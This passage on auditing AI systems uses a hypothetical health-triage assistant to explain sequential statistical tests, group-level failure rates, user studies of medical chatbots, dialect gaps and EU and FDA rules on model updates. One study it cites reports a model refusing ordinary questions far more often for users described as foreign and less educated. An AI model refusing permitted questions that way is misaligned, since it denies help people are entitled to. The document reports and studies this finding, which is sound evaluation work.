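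A criterion that covers every possible group above a minimum size is also much stricter than it looks. Suppose the minimum is 5% of emergencies and the same message always gets the same result. Someone could put all the messages that fail into one group and add others until the group reaches 5%. To keep the miss rate in that group below 2%, the assistant could miss at most 0.1% of all emergencies. For the health assistant, it would make more sense to cover only groups with a description that a nurse would recognize, such as "carers writing in Spanish".

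### Tests that allow continual checking

The calculation that gives 149 assumes that the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. An auditor of a system in use will want to check the results every week and stop when they are bad enough, but with ordinary tests this makes false alarms more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, testing ten times as the data accumulate raises the chance of at least one to about 19%, and an auditor who never stops testing will eventually reject a good system.

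Betting can avoid this problem. Suppose a sceptic thinks the assistant misses more than 2% of emergencies and starts with a stake of 1. Each failure multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each correct answer multiplies it by 97/98. If the true miss rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × 97/98 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is lower, the sceptic loses on average.

Suppose 1,000 sceptics play the fair game separately and each stops on reaching 20. Their combined stake averages 1,000 at any time, so on average at most 50 of them can hold 20. The chance that a sceptic's stake ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%, however often anyone looks at it. More generally, by Ville's inequality, an auditor who raises the alarm when the stake reaches 1/α has at most a probability α of ever raising it falsely.

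At November's rate of 2.8%, the stake would typically reach 20 after about 2,200 emergencies. If the auditor bet only on carers, whose rate is 6%, it would take about 200.

The same method can show that a system passes. The auditor now bets that the failure rate is below 2%. With the boldest bet, the stake is multiplied by 1/0.98 after each correct answer but lost entirely at the first failure. The stake reaches 20.3 after 149 correct answers in a row, so this bet is equivalent to the zero-failure test. With smaller bets, the auditor keeps some of the stake after a failure but needs more answers to reach a pass. Even the best fixed bet would need about 12,000 emergencies to show that May's rate of 1.7% is below 2%. At 50,000 emergencies a year, that would take about three months, and the users may have changed by then.

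Chugg and colleagues use bets to test whether a system treats two groups differently. In each round, a sceptic bets on the difference between the system's outputs for one person from each group. The time needed to detect a difference is roughly inversely proportional to its square, and the auditor can set a tolerance so that trivial differences don't count. They compared betting with ordinary tests on data about credit defaults, income and health insurance. Repeating an ordinary test without correction was occasionally faster, but only with false-alarm rates above 50%. A corrected version kept false alarms down on stable data but was slower than betting, and it could still exceed the permitted number of false alarms when the model changed during the test.

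The bet against the assistant doesn't require a stable population, only that the chance of failure stays at or below 2% for each new conversation, whoever is writing. But a good record can delay the alarm. After 1,000 emergencies at May's rate, the sceptic's stake would typically have shrunk to about 0.04, and detecting November's rate would take about twice as long as it would from a fresh start. Zhou and colleagues include versions that look for when the failure rate changed. An auditor can also start new bets at intervals, provided their combined chance of a false alarm stays within 5%.

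The threshold of 1/α can be stricter than necessary for a short series. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a method that judges a language model's work step by step, using a looser threshold learned from earlier examples. The looser threshold detects more problems, but its limit on false alarms holds only for most sets of examples, so an auditor with an unlucky set could exceed the limit without knowing it.

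*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes an audit in which the auditor queries a fixed model until there is enough evidence to decide whether its unfairness is within a stated tolerance. The tolerance applies to a reference distribution, a description of the people and cases the model will encounter. If the real users differ from that description, even a correct verdict may not hold for them.

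### Conformal methods

A provider can adjust the assistant to meet the limit instead of checking whether it already does. Suppose the assistant gives each message an urgency score and advises urgent care at or above a cutoff. The provider scores 1,000 known emergencies, sorts them from most to least urgent, and sets the cutoff at the 981st score. A new emergency then has a chance of at most 20 in 1,001, just under 2%, of scoring below the cutoff. This method, called conformal prediction, works even if the scores are poor, although the assistant will then send many healthy people to hospital.

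The guarantee requires the new emergency to be exchangeable with the 1,000 old ones, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. This is a weaker condition than independence, but it fails if a newspaper article sends thousands of pensioners to the assistant. The guarantee is also an average over the groups, so carers could still fare much worse than others.

The provider can set a separate cutoff for each group, but a 2% limit requires at least 49 emergencies per group. With fewer, the only safe cutoff sends everybody in the group to hospital. With 49, the limit is met on average over all the sets of 49 that the provider might have collected. To be 95% confident that the cutoff from one particular set is good enough, the provider again needs 149.

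Conformal Fairness, a related method that Vadlamani and colleagues point to, extends these ideas to differences between groups. The auditor uses a separate set of cases, which must be exchangeable with those used for calibration. The cases need not be independent, as is usually assumed, but the audit data must still resemble the calibration data. If a provider calibrates in May, a change in its mix of users by November undermines the guarantee. Reweighting can restore the guarantee if the auditor knows how the mix has changed.

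### Monitoring constraint violations under uncertainty

In a paper presented at the data-mining conference KDD in 2026, Vadlamani and colleagues propose making uncertainty part of the verdict. They describe auditing as a statistical problem of "monitoring constraint violations under uncertainty", where the constraint might be the 2% limit. The auditor keeps estimating the risk that the system violates the constraint, rather than certifying the system once, and someone intervenes when that risk becomes too high. The results also guide the next update of the model, and the audit counts as a success if the updated model passes.

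For the health assistant, the verdict after 17 failures in 1,000 might be that there is about a 70% probability that the true failure rate is below 2%, assuming every possible rate was equally likely beforehand. A clinic could decide that 70% isn't enough, which it couldn't do if it saw only a "pass" at 1.7%.

The proposal suits systems whose users change, because it does not depend on old verdicts remaining valid. But it is a position paper and leaves the hardest choices to others. Vadlamani and colleagues acknowledge that fairness has some legal definitions, while much work on safety relies on people recognizing unsafe behaviour when they see it. They also ask who would audit any AI model that the auditor uses to judge the answers. Someone must also decide how much risk should trigger an intervention.

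The correct label for a conversation may arrive late or never. If doctors need three weeks to label a conversation, an assistant that handles 50,000 emergencies a year will handle almost 2,900 before the auditor sees the first result from a new mix of users. At November's rate, it would miss about 80 of them. Statistical methods for detecting a change sooner are of little use without labels, but a provider can monitor the mix of users itself, which it often knows before the labels arrive.

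### What no formula repairs

Reviewing more conversations doesn't correct for missing or wrong information about users. If the provider never recorded who was writing, the auditor can't divide 17 failures in 1,000 conversations among groups. Software can guess a user's language fairly well but not whether the user is 30 or 70. Wrong guesses also make the groups look more alike than they are. If a fifth of the people recorded as writing in a second language are really writing in their first, that group's measured failure rate falls from 4% to 3.4%. Asking users directly gives better data but takes away some of their privacy, and people in an emergency shouldn't have to fill in a form.

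Labels can also be wrong. If the reviewers notice only 80% of the assistant's failures, 149 cases without a recorded failure support a limit of 2.5%, and the auditor needs 186 such cases to support 2%. As with ACME's scanners, someone has to measure that 80% first. The definition of failure matters too, as it did for "advises urgent care". *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that measured failure rates are particularly sensitive to where the line is drawn between a safe answer and a failure to refuse a harmful request. It recommends checking cases close to that line separately.

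The formulas also count each conversation as a new, independent piece of evidence. The stress test repeatedly sends the same prompt to the same model, which is a good way to learn how reliably the model answers that prompt. But a thousand answers to one message about chest pain reveal almost nothing about strokes. A common correction for cases that come in clusters of equal size is:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

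Here m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between their results. Suppose an auditor writes 50 descriptions of emergencies and has software reword each one into 20 versions. With a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 conversations provide about as much evidence as 149 independent ones. If the auditor assumes a correlation of zero, they overestimate the amount of evidence almost sevenfold.

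Finally, some users search for the answer they want. A man with chest pain who doesn't want to go to hospital may reword his message in new conversations until the assistant reassures him. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of producing dangerous advice, ten attempts give him an 18% chance of receiving it at least once, even though the failure rate per conversation is still 2%. An auditor can detect this only by counting all of one person's attempts as a single case, which requires records that link them.

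## How measured safety differs between users and places of use

The health assistant's failure rates for different groups are invented, but researchers have measured such differences in real systems. They have also found that a model can do well on a complete written case but much worse when a member of the public describes the same case to it.

### Medical advice with and without a person

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized study with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, using a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant read a scenario, imagined being the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions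 behind that choice.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses, at most two per person. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, then repeated the study with GPT-4o playing the patients.

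| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people given a model, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

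Users often gave the models incomplete information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the whole scenario. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description, and that the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Users were also little better than chance at picking out the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct, while 39% of the conditions that users finally listed were correct.

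In one scenario the patient has bleeding around the brain. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the participant told to seek emergency care had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a detail a doctor would have asked about. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests with complete cases leave out this questioning. It cites a classic study in which the referral letter and the patient's own account led doctors to the eventual diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases.

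The health assistant's criterion would probably miss this failure, because it counts only emergencies that doctors can recognize from the user's messages. An auditor can detect it by giving participants scenarios with a known answer, as Bean and colleagues did, and recording what each person decides to do.

The fall from 95% to under 35% is for naming conditions. On choosing the level of care, which matters more for the health assistant, the models were right only 56% of the time on their own, and the further drop with Llama 3 was not statistically significant. The models date from 2024, and the participants were not ill. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them will do better too.

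The simulated patients scored higher than the real participants, and their scores were also poor predictors of which scenarios people would find easier. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than another, real participants scored only two to three points higher on the level of care, and the same or slightly lower on naming conditions. If the simulated patients had predicted people well, both differences would have been about ten points. These estimates are rough, with ten scenarios per model, but they suggest that an auditor can't correct simulated results by subtracting a fixed amount.

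### Dialect, language and personal circumstances

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to use an AI customer-service agent based on GPT-4o for tasks such as returning an order. Each person did four tasks, and most groups had about 40 people. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks.

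The gap widened with age. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Among young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria, the rates were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the countries did not differ significantly. For the American comparison, the researchers recruited white speakers of the standard dialect and Black speakers of the other, so the study can't fully separate dialect from other differences between the groups.

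The effect of less fluent English looks smaller, at least for writing tasks. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used software to translate Chinese users' requests into English at different levels of fluency, and sent 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models. The models rarely copied misspellings, but badly organized requests with a limited vocabulary tended to get answers with the same faults. Improving one aspect of fluency by one step on a four-point scale raised answer quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. Going from the worst level to the best on one aspect would therefore add at most about 0.4 points. Individual answers could still be dangerous even if the average effect is small, and the study did not test medical advice.

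Results on harmful requests in different languages conflict. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, with the same 75 requests in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 out of 375 (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) compared 13 newer models in ten languages and found a gap of at most one percentage point between languages with a lot of training text and those with little for the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations and found that 22 were easier to misuse in English than in languages with little training text.

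An auditor therefore can't assume that a safety gap between languages in one model will appear in another, or that English is the safest language. These tests measure only whether a model helps with harmful requests, so an assistant could refuse every such request in Swahili and still fail to recognize a heart attack that a user describes in Swahili.

The same answer can also be safe for one person and dangerous for another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to common questions about health and money. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. An AI judge then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7, once without a profile and once with one.

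When the judge had no profile of the user, the answers scored about 5, which meant "safe". When the judge had a profile showing that the user was highly vulnerable, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with low vulnerability, they scored 5 to 6. The researchers then included up to five facts about the user in the question, so that the model could adapt its answer. The score for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge without the profile.

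Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge against human experts. A judge that reads about a client's debts and chronic illness may lower its rating regardless of the answer's content, so the two-point drop is weak evidence of how much harm the answers would do. The direction of the drop is more believable, since it was the same for all three models and both subjects. It also fits common sense, because "try some gentle exercise" is good advice for most people but bad for someone with an unstable heart condition.

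### One sepsis model in several hospitals

Places of use can differ as much as users do. In 2018, Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* summarizes a 2021 validation by Andrew Wong and colleagues, in which the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

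The sepsis model's AUC was 0.63, lower than earlier reports suggested. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, external validations of this first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital could have read a favourable study and then installed a model that did no better than chance on its own patients.

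In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had all tuned it. The study compared the health systems at whatever score threshold caught 60% of the sepsis cases analysed.

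| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Visits with sepsis, among those analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The second version did better than the first in every health system, but the score needed to catch 60% of cases varied widely between systems. If Michigan used Emory's alarm threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

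A site with a higher AUC can still have a larger share of false alarms. MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, mainly because sepsis is rarer at MetroHealth. At its 60% setting, the model wrongly flags about 4% of MetroHealth's patients without sepsis. If 6.4% of MetroHealth's patients had sepsis, as in Oregon, about half of those flagged would have it, instead of 20%. MetroHealth would fail a criterion that at least a quarter of flagged patients must have sepsis, largely because a smaller proportion of its patients have the condition.

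The last row also affects the comparison. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases in Michigan and 54% at Emory. An auditor can leave them out if the criterion is how well the model ranks patients, but must count them if it is how many patients the model warns about in time.

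Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals validate the model locally before relying on it, but a single local test goes out of date. The researchers collected their data immediately after each installation, for only two months at Emory, so the figures don't show how the model performs after a few years of new patients and changed routines. More than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025, by Epic's count, so even a thorough study of the second version left many hospitals without current results for the version they used.

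The clinics using the health assistant would find local validation harder than these hospitals did. Hospital staff eventually find out which patients had sepsis, but clinics seldom find out which of their website's users were having a heart attack. Small clinics would also see too few emergencies to test the assistant on their own.

### Four ways to represent users

Auditors can write the users' messages themselves, have software play the users, recruit people, or sample real conversations. The table compares what each method can and can't show.

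| Method | Can show | Can't show | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts | Whether a different wording or background changes the answer | What people leave out, or do with the answer | Models named a condition in 94.9% of full scenarios, people using them in under 34.5% |
| Simulated users | Failures that develop over several messages | How often real people would run into them | 76.0 for the best simulator on a similarity index where people score 92.7 |
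| Recruited participants | What people write, understand and decide | How they act when frightened or in pain | 92.7 between groups of participants, but no figure for real patients |
| Sampled real conversations | Who uses the system and what they ask | What was wrong with them, or what happened next | The reference for the other methods, within these limits |

Scripted tests are best for isolating a cause. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies in front of identical multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus refused almost 11% of the questions when the biography described a foreign user with little education, compared with 3.6% with no biography. Only the biography changed, so it must have caused the difference. But few people introduce themselves like this, and the researchers warn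 that their generated biographies were caricatures that may have exaggerated the effect. The models tested are also long out of date.

A model can give the same wrong answer every time a scripted test is repeated. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, tested a model with Japanese descriptions of symptoms and invented patients. Settings that made the model's answers more repeatable did not stop it from recommending too little care in urgent cases. Results from scripted tests also depend on how the auditor asks the questions. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a structured test in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the test format causes some of the failure measured in consumer health AI.

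Simulated users can hold a whole conversation with an AI agent, but they tend to make its task too easy. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators brought the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. People wrote short messages that left out details, and they complained when the agent made mistakes. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages.

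The similarity index in the table comes from this study. It combines measures of how users write, share information, ask for clarification and react to errors with how often the agent succeeds and how users rate it. In a small trial, the researchers told one simulator to behave more like the people they had observed, and its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks. Combining simulators with different habits narrowed the gap somewhat.

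Simulators are less accurate for some groups than for others, which is a more serious problem for an audit. Seshadri and colleagues compared the agent's success with simulated and real users at each level of difficulty. The average gap between simulated and real results was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation was therefore least reliable for the group that the agent served worst. Changing only the model that played the customer also moved the agent's success rate on the full set of shopping tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

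Recruited participants avoid most of these problems, but they are acting out a scenario. A participant who reads that a headache is "sudden" may repeat the word, while a real patient has to notice that the suddenness matters. Participants' opinions are also a poor measure of safety. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the benchmark's automatic check to be successful. When the task is returning a pair of shoes, the customer may well be right and the check too strict, but a man whose chest pain the assistant wrongly dismissed may also be satisfied with the conversation.

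Records of real sessions show who uses a deployed system. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 sessions on the public symptom checker Symptomate over 28 weeks in 2025. The records included age, sex, symptoms, the recommended level of care and what people said they would do next. A provider could use such data to find groups that its tests had left out. However, the study excluded people who didn't complete a session, and those who said they would see a doctor may not have done so.

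Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare systems broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. This seems sensible for the health assistant if the participants include the kinds of people whom simulators imitate worst. If the provider instead recruits young, fluent speakers of standard English, it will mostly confirm the results that were already the most reliable.

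### Sensitive data

Reporting results by group requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Privacy advocates can object that this takes the data people most want to protect, such as ethnicity, religion or illness. Those data could leak, or the provider could use them for something else. Publishing results for small groups could also help someone identify their members. MetroHealth, for example, recorded only seven sepsis patients in the category "other race", and a result for seven people would show almost nothing about the model.

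An audit can often do without sensitive records of every user. Seshadri and colleagues recruited volunteers who stated their own race and dialect. Wong and colleagues checked the sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity using data the hospitals already held. They analysed each site separately and combined only the results, so no patient data moved between sites. Invented profiles, like those of Kempermann and colleagues, need no personal data, but they can't show how real people behave.

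These methods make estimates less precise. Even with 227,091 visits, the sepsis study had only 198 Asian patients with sepsis, 30 of them at MetroHealth. If the model caught 18 of those 30, its true detection rate for that group could be from about 41% to 77%. Pooling patient records across hospitals would not help measure a difference that exists at only one of them.

Under the EU's original AI Act, a special rule let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the July 2026 amendments extend this legal basis to other AI systems and models. The use must be strictly necessary, and organizations must first consider whether non-sensitive or synthetic data would do. They must also use safeguards such as pseudonyms, access controls, limits on sharing and timely deletion.

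The evidence on simulated users could help a provider meet the necessity test, because it suggests that they are a poor substitute for real people in the groups in question. The provider can delete individual records and still repeat its audits if it keeps the totals for each group, although nobody can then divide the old results into new groups. But the amendments create no duty to look for bias, so a provider can still choose not to find out how its system treats a minority, though it can't as easily cite the lack of a legal basis as a reason.

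The privacy objection is strongest against permanently labelling everyone who uses a system, and much weaker against a study of paid volunteers. It also doesn't cover many of the differences that matter most for the health assistant, such as age, the language of the conversation and whether someone is writing for a relative. These are personal data, but EU law doesn't put them in its specially protected categories. The messages do fall into those categories because they concern health, but the assistant has to process them anyway to answer them.

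## Which changes require a new assessment

Even an audit that gives results for every group describes only the version the auditor tested. If the health assistant's provider rewrites its instructions in June, the clinics need to know whether the verdict from May still holds. Auditing everything again after every change would be safe but would take a lot of work. With weekly changes, 1,000 emergency conversations per audit and three doctors reading each conversation, the doctors would have to do 156,000 readings a year.

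Regulators of other products avoid this by sorting changes. The company describes the change, and someone decides whether it affects the grounds for the original approval. The assessor then reuses the old evidence, adds to it or starts again.

### Changes to aircraft and security products

Under European aviation rules, a change to a certified design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that bears on airworthiness. All other changes are major. An approved design company can usually approve minor changes itself, while major ones normally go to EASA. Even a major change usually leaves the type certificate in place, and the maker tests only what the change affects. The maker needs a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that EASA would have to investigate almost the whole design again.

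Some major changes must also meet the latest safety rules instead of those that applied to the original design. This applies, for example, when the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. An auditor could use the same test for the health assistant by checking after each change whether the assumptions in its safety case still hold.

Auditors can identify which changes require a new assessment only if the company describes the changes fully. In 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration approved the Boeing 737 MAX as an amendment to a type certificate from 1967. Flight-control software that was new to the model contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing had expanded the software's role during development, and the officials assessing the aircraft did not have complete information about the software.

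The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, has a similar procedure called assurance continuity. The developer writes an impact analysis that lists each change and the evidence it affects. If the effects are minor, the certification body can use this analysis to extend the certificate to the new version. If they are major, a laboratory evaluates the product again but can reuse results for the parts that stayed the same. The EU's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria also allows an unchanged product to be reassessed when the threats to it have changed, since a card that was secure in 2020 may be vulnerable to an attack invented in 2025.

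### The EU's test for substantial modification

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system (Article 43(4)). Under Article 3(23), a change made after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight, or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed. Whoever makes such a modification becomes the system's provider, so a clinic that edits the health assistant's instructions could take on all of a provider's duties.

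The Act's preamble explains this rule in *Recital 128*, reproduced by the European Commission. The recital treats a system as new whenever a change "may affect" its compliance, while Article 3(23) requires that compliance "is affected". A provider often can't tell whether a change has affected accuracy without testing the new version, so under the article's wording it may have to do part of the new assessment to find out whether it needs one. The recital's examples, a new operating system or software architecture, suggest a broad rule, since a new operating system seldom changes what a model answers.

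Under the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on EU product rules, a company reassessing a modified product doesn't have to repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects that the modification didn't affect. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, cites this guidance.

For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act also treats changes as not substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them in the initial conformity assessment and documented them. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) extends this exemption to periodic retraining, provided that the provider has defined the permitted updates and the expected shifts in performance. Providers of systems that don't learn by themselves can probably plan updates in the same way, because the general definition excludes changes that the provider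 foresaw or planned.

The European Commission's *Article 96* requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. It had apparently not done so by early December 2026. CERRE wants the guidelines to list changes that do and do not count as substantial, like the lists that already exist for medical software.

### Five changes to the health assistant

Suppose the assistant counts as high-risk and has passed a conformity assessment for use by adults on clinics' and insurers' websites. The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the table gives likely answers rather than settled ones.

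| Change | New assessment unlikely if | New assessment likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new data | The data are of the same kind, and the results stay within limits that the provider assessed in advance | The data are of a new kind, or the results fall outside those limits |
| New system prompt | It corrects the spelling of a greeting | It changes how or when the assistant advises urgent care |
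| New tool | The first assessment covered the tool and its limits | The assistant can now do something nobody assessed, such as book appointments |
| Supplier's silent model update | The provider planned for updates of this kind, and the new model passes the planned tests | The update changes accuracy or robustness in a way nobody planned for |
| Marketing to schools | The first assessment covered teenagers and schools | It covered only adults on clinics' and insurers' websites |

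Whether retraining requires a new assessment depends largely on which limits the provider wrote down. Suppose retraining changes the failure rate from 1% to 0.7% for patients writing in their first language, from 4% to 5% for those writing in a second language, and from 6% to 7% for carers. With May's mix of users, the overall rate falls from 1.70% to 1.66%. A plan that limits only the overall rate would permit this update, although the assistant now fails more often for the two groups that account for a fifth of emergencies. CERRE describes a similar risk for a hiring system that an employer regularly retrains on the last twelve months of applications.

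The system prompt is the set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Changing a single sentence in it can matter as much as retraining. For example, if the provider adds "reassure the user first", the assistant may move the advice to go to hospital from the first line of its reply to the last, and so fail a criterion that requires the advice to come first. CERRE lists revised prompts that unlock new capabilities among the changes that may alter a system's risks, along with fine-tuning and reconfigured filters.

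A new tool usually adds hazards, such as the earlier example of an assistant offering a Thursday appointment to someone with chest pain. The tool also undermines any part of the safety case that relied on the assistant being unable to act.

The hardest case is when the supplier updates the underlying model without telling the assistant's provider. Article 3(23) covers changes to a system without specifying who must make them, so such an update can be a substantial modification of the assistant. Foreseeing that the supplier will release updates at some point does not amount to assessing them. But the provider may not know that anything has changed, and then nobody starts a new assessment. CERRE finds that the Act gives little guidance on how companies should tell each other about modifications. The provider's best protection is a contract that requires notice of updates and lets it keep the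 old version while it tests the new one.

Marketing the assistant to schools changes no software, but the provider's marketing is part of the evidence for the intended purpose. Ferrario and Hatherley treat a new target population as a change of purpose. CERRE considers the law less clear when a purpose expands within a single listed use, as when a retailer extends a hiring tool from entry-level jobs to all its jobs. The case for a new assessment of the assistant is strong because teenagers have different emergencies from adults and may describe them differently.

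Assessing each system separately can miss an update's effects on other systems. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses a program that estimates how risky an operation is for each patient. A second program, from another company, monitors patients after surgery and uses stricter alarm limits for those the first program rated high-risk. The first company then recalibrates its program under a plan it declared in advance, making it more accurate for older patients. This update is probably not a substantial modification, but the second program now receives ratings unlike those its makers tested it with, and may become worse at detecting complications even though it has not changed.

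### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

American medical device regulation has a more detailed system for planned changes. A manufacturer normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalized in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. The table uses invented examples about software that marks fractures on X-rays.

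| Part | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, in enough detail to test it | Retrain the software on images from a second brand of scanner |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release the update, with acceptance criteria | Release the new version only if it finds at least 950 of 1,000 fractures in new images from each brand |
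| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together, and how the protocol controls the risks | Retraining could make the software worse on the old scanner, so the test covers both |

If the new version finds only 930 fractures on one of the scanners, it fails, and the manufacturer is not allowed to release it under the plan. The manufacturer may want to retrain and try again, so the protocol should also cover repeated attempts. On a single scanner, a version whose true detection rate is 94% has about a 10% chance of finding 950 or more fractures in the test. If the manufacturer tests five such versions, each on fresh images, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

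The planned changes must keep the device within its intended use, so the manufacturer can't use a plan to turn fracture software into a tumour detector. In February 2020, the FDA authorized an early plan of this kind for Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart.

The FDA reviews a plan before the manufacturer may rely on it. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the EU's AI Act, such as hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it also decides what it has "foreseen". An authority might not review that decision until something has gone wrong.

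An FDA-style plan would suit the health assistant's retraining better than its supplier's updates, because the provider can describe next quarter's data fairly well but doesn't know what the supplier will change in its model. The provider could still specify tests that any new model has to pass. The FDA would probably find "whatever model our supplier releases next" too vague a description of a modification, but the provider could find the tests useful internally.

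### Updates to general-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no initial conformity assessment that fixes an intended purpose, so the test for substantial modification has no baseline for judging a new version. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 instead give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, which the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. The report explains why risks such as help with building biological weapons are acceptable.

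The company must update this report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. The Code's examples include:

- new capabilities that come from further training, additional tools or more computing power per answer
- material changes in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- serious incidents or near misses
- findings that cast doubt on the earlier tests.

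If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. It must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities have not changed.

This rule has an advantage over the test for substantial modification because it depends on whether the safety argument still holds, and it applies even if only the model's use has changed. But it leaves the first judgement to the company. It is also meant for large-scale dangers, so the model's developer would probably not have to update its report if a new version made the health assistant miss more heart attacks.

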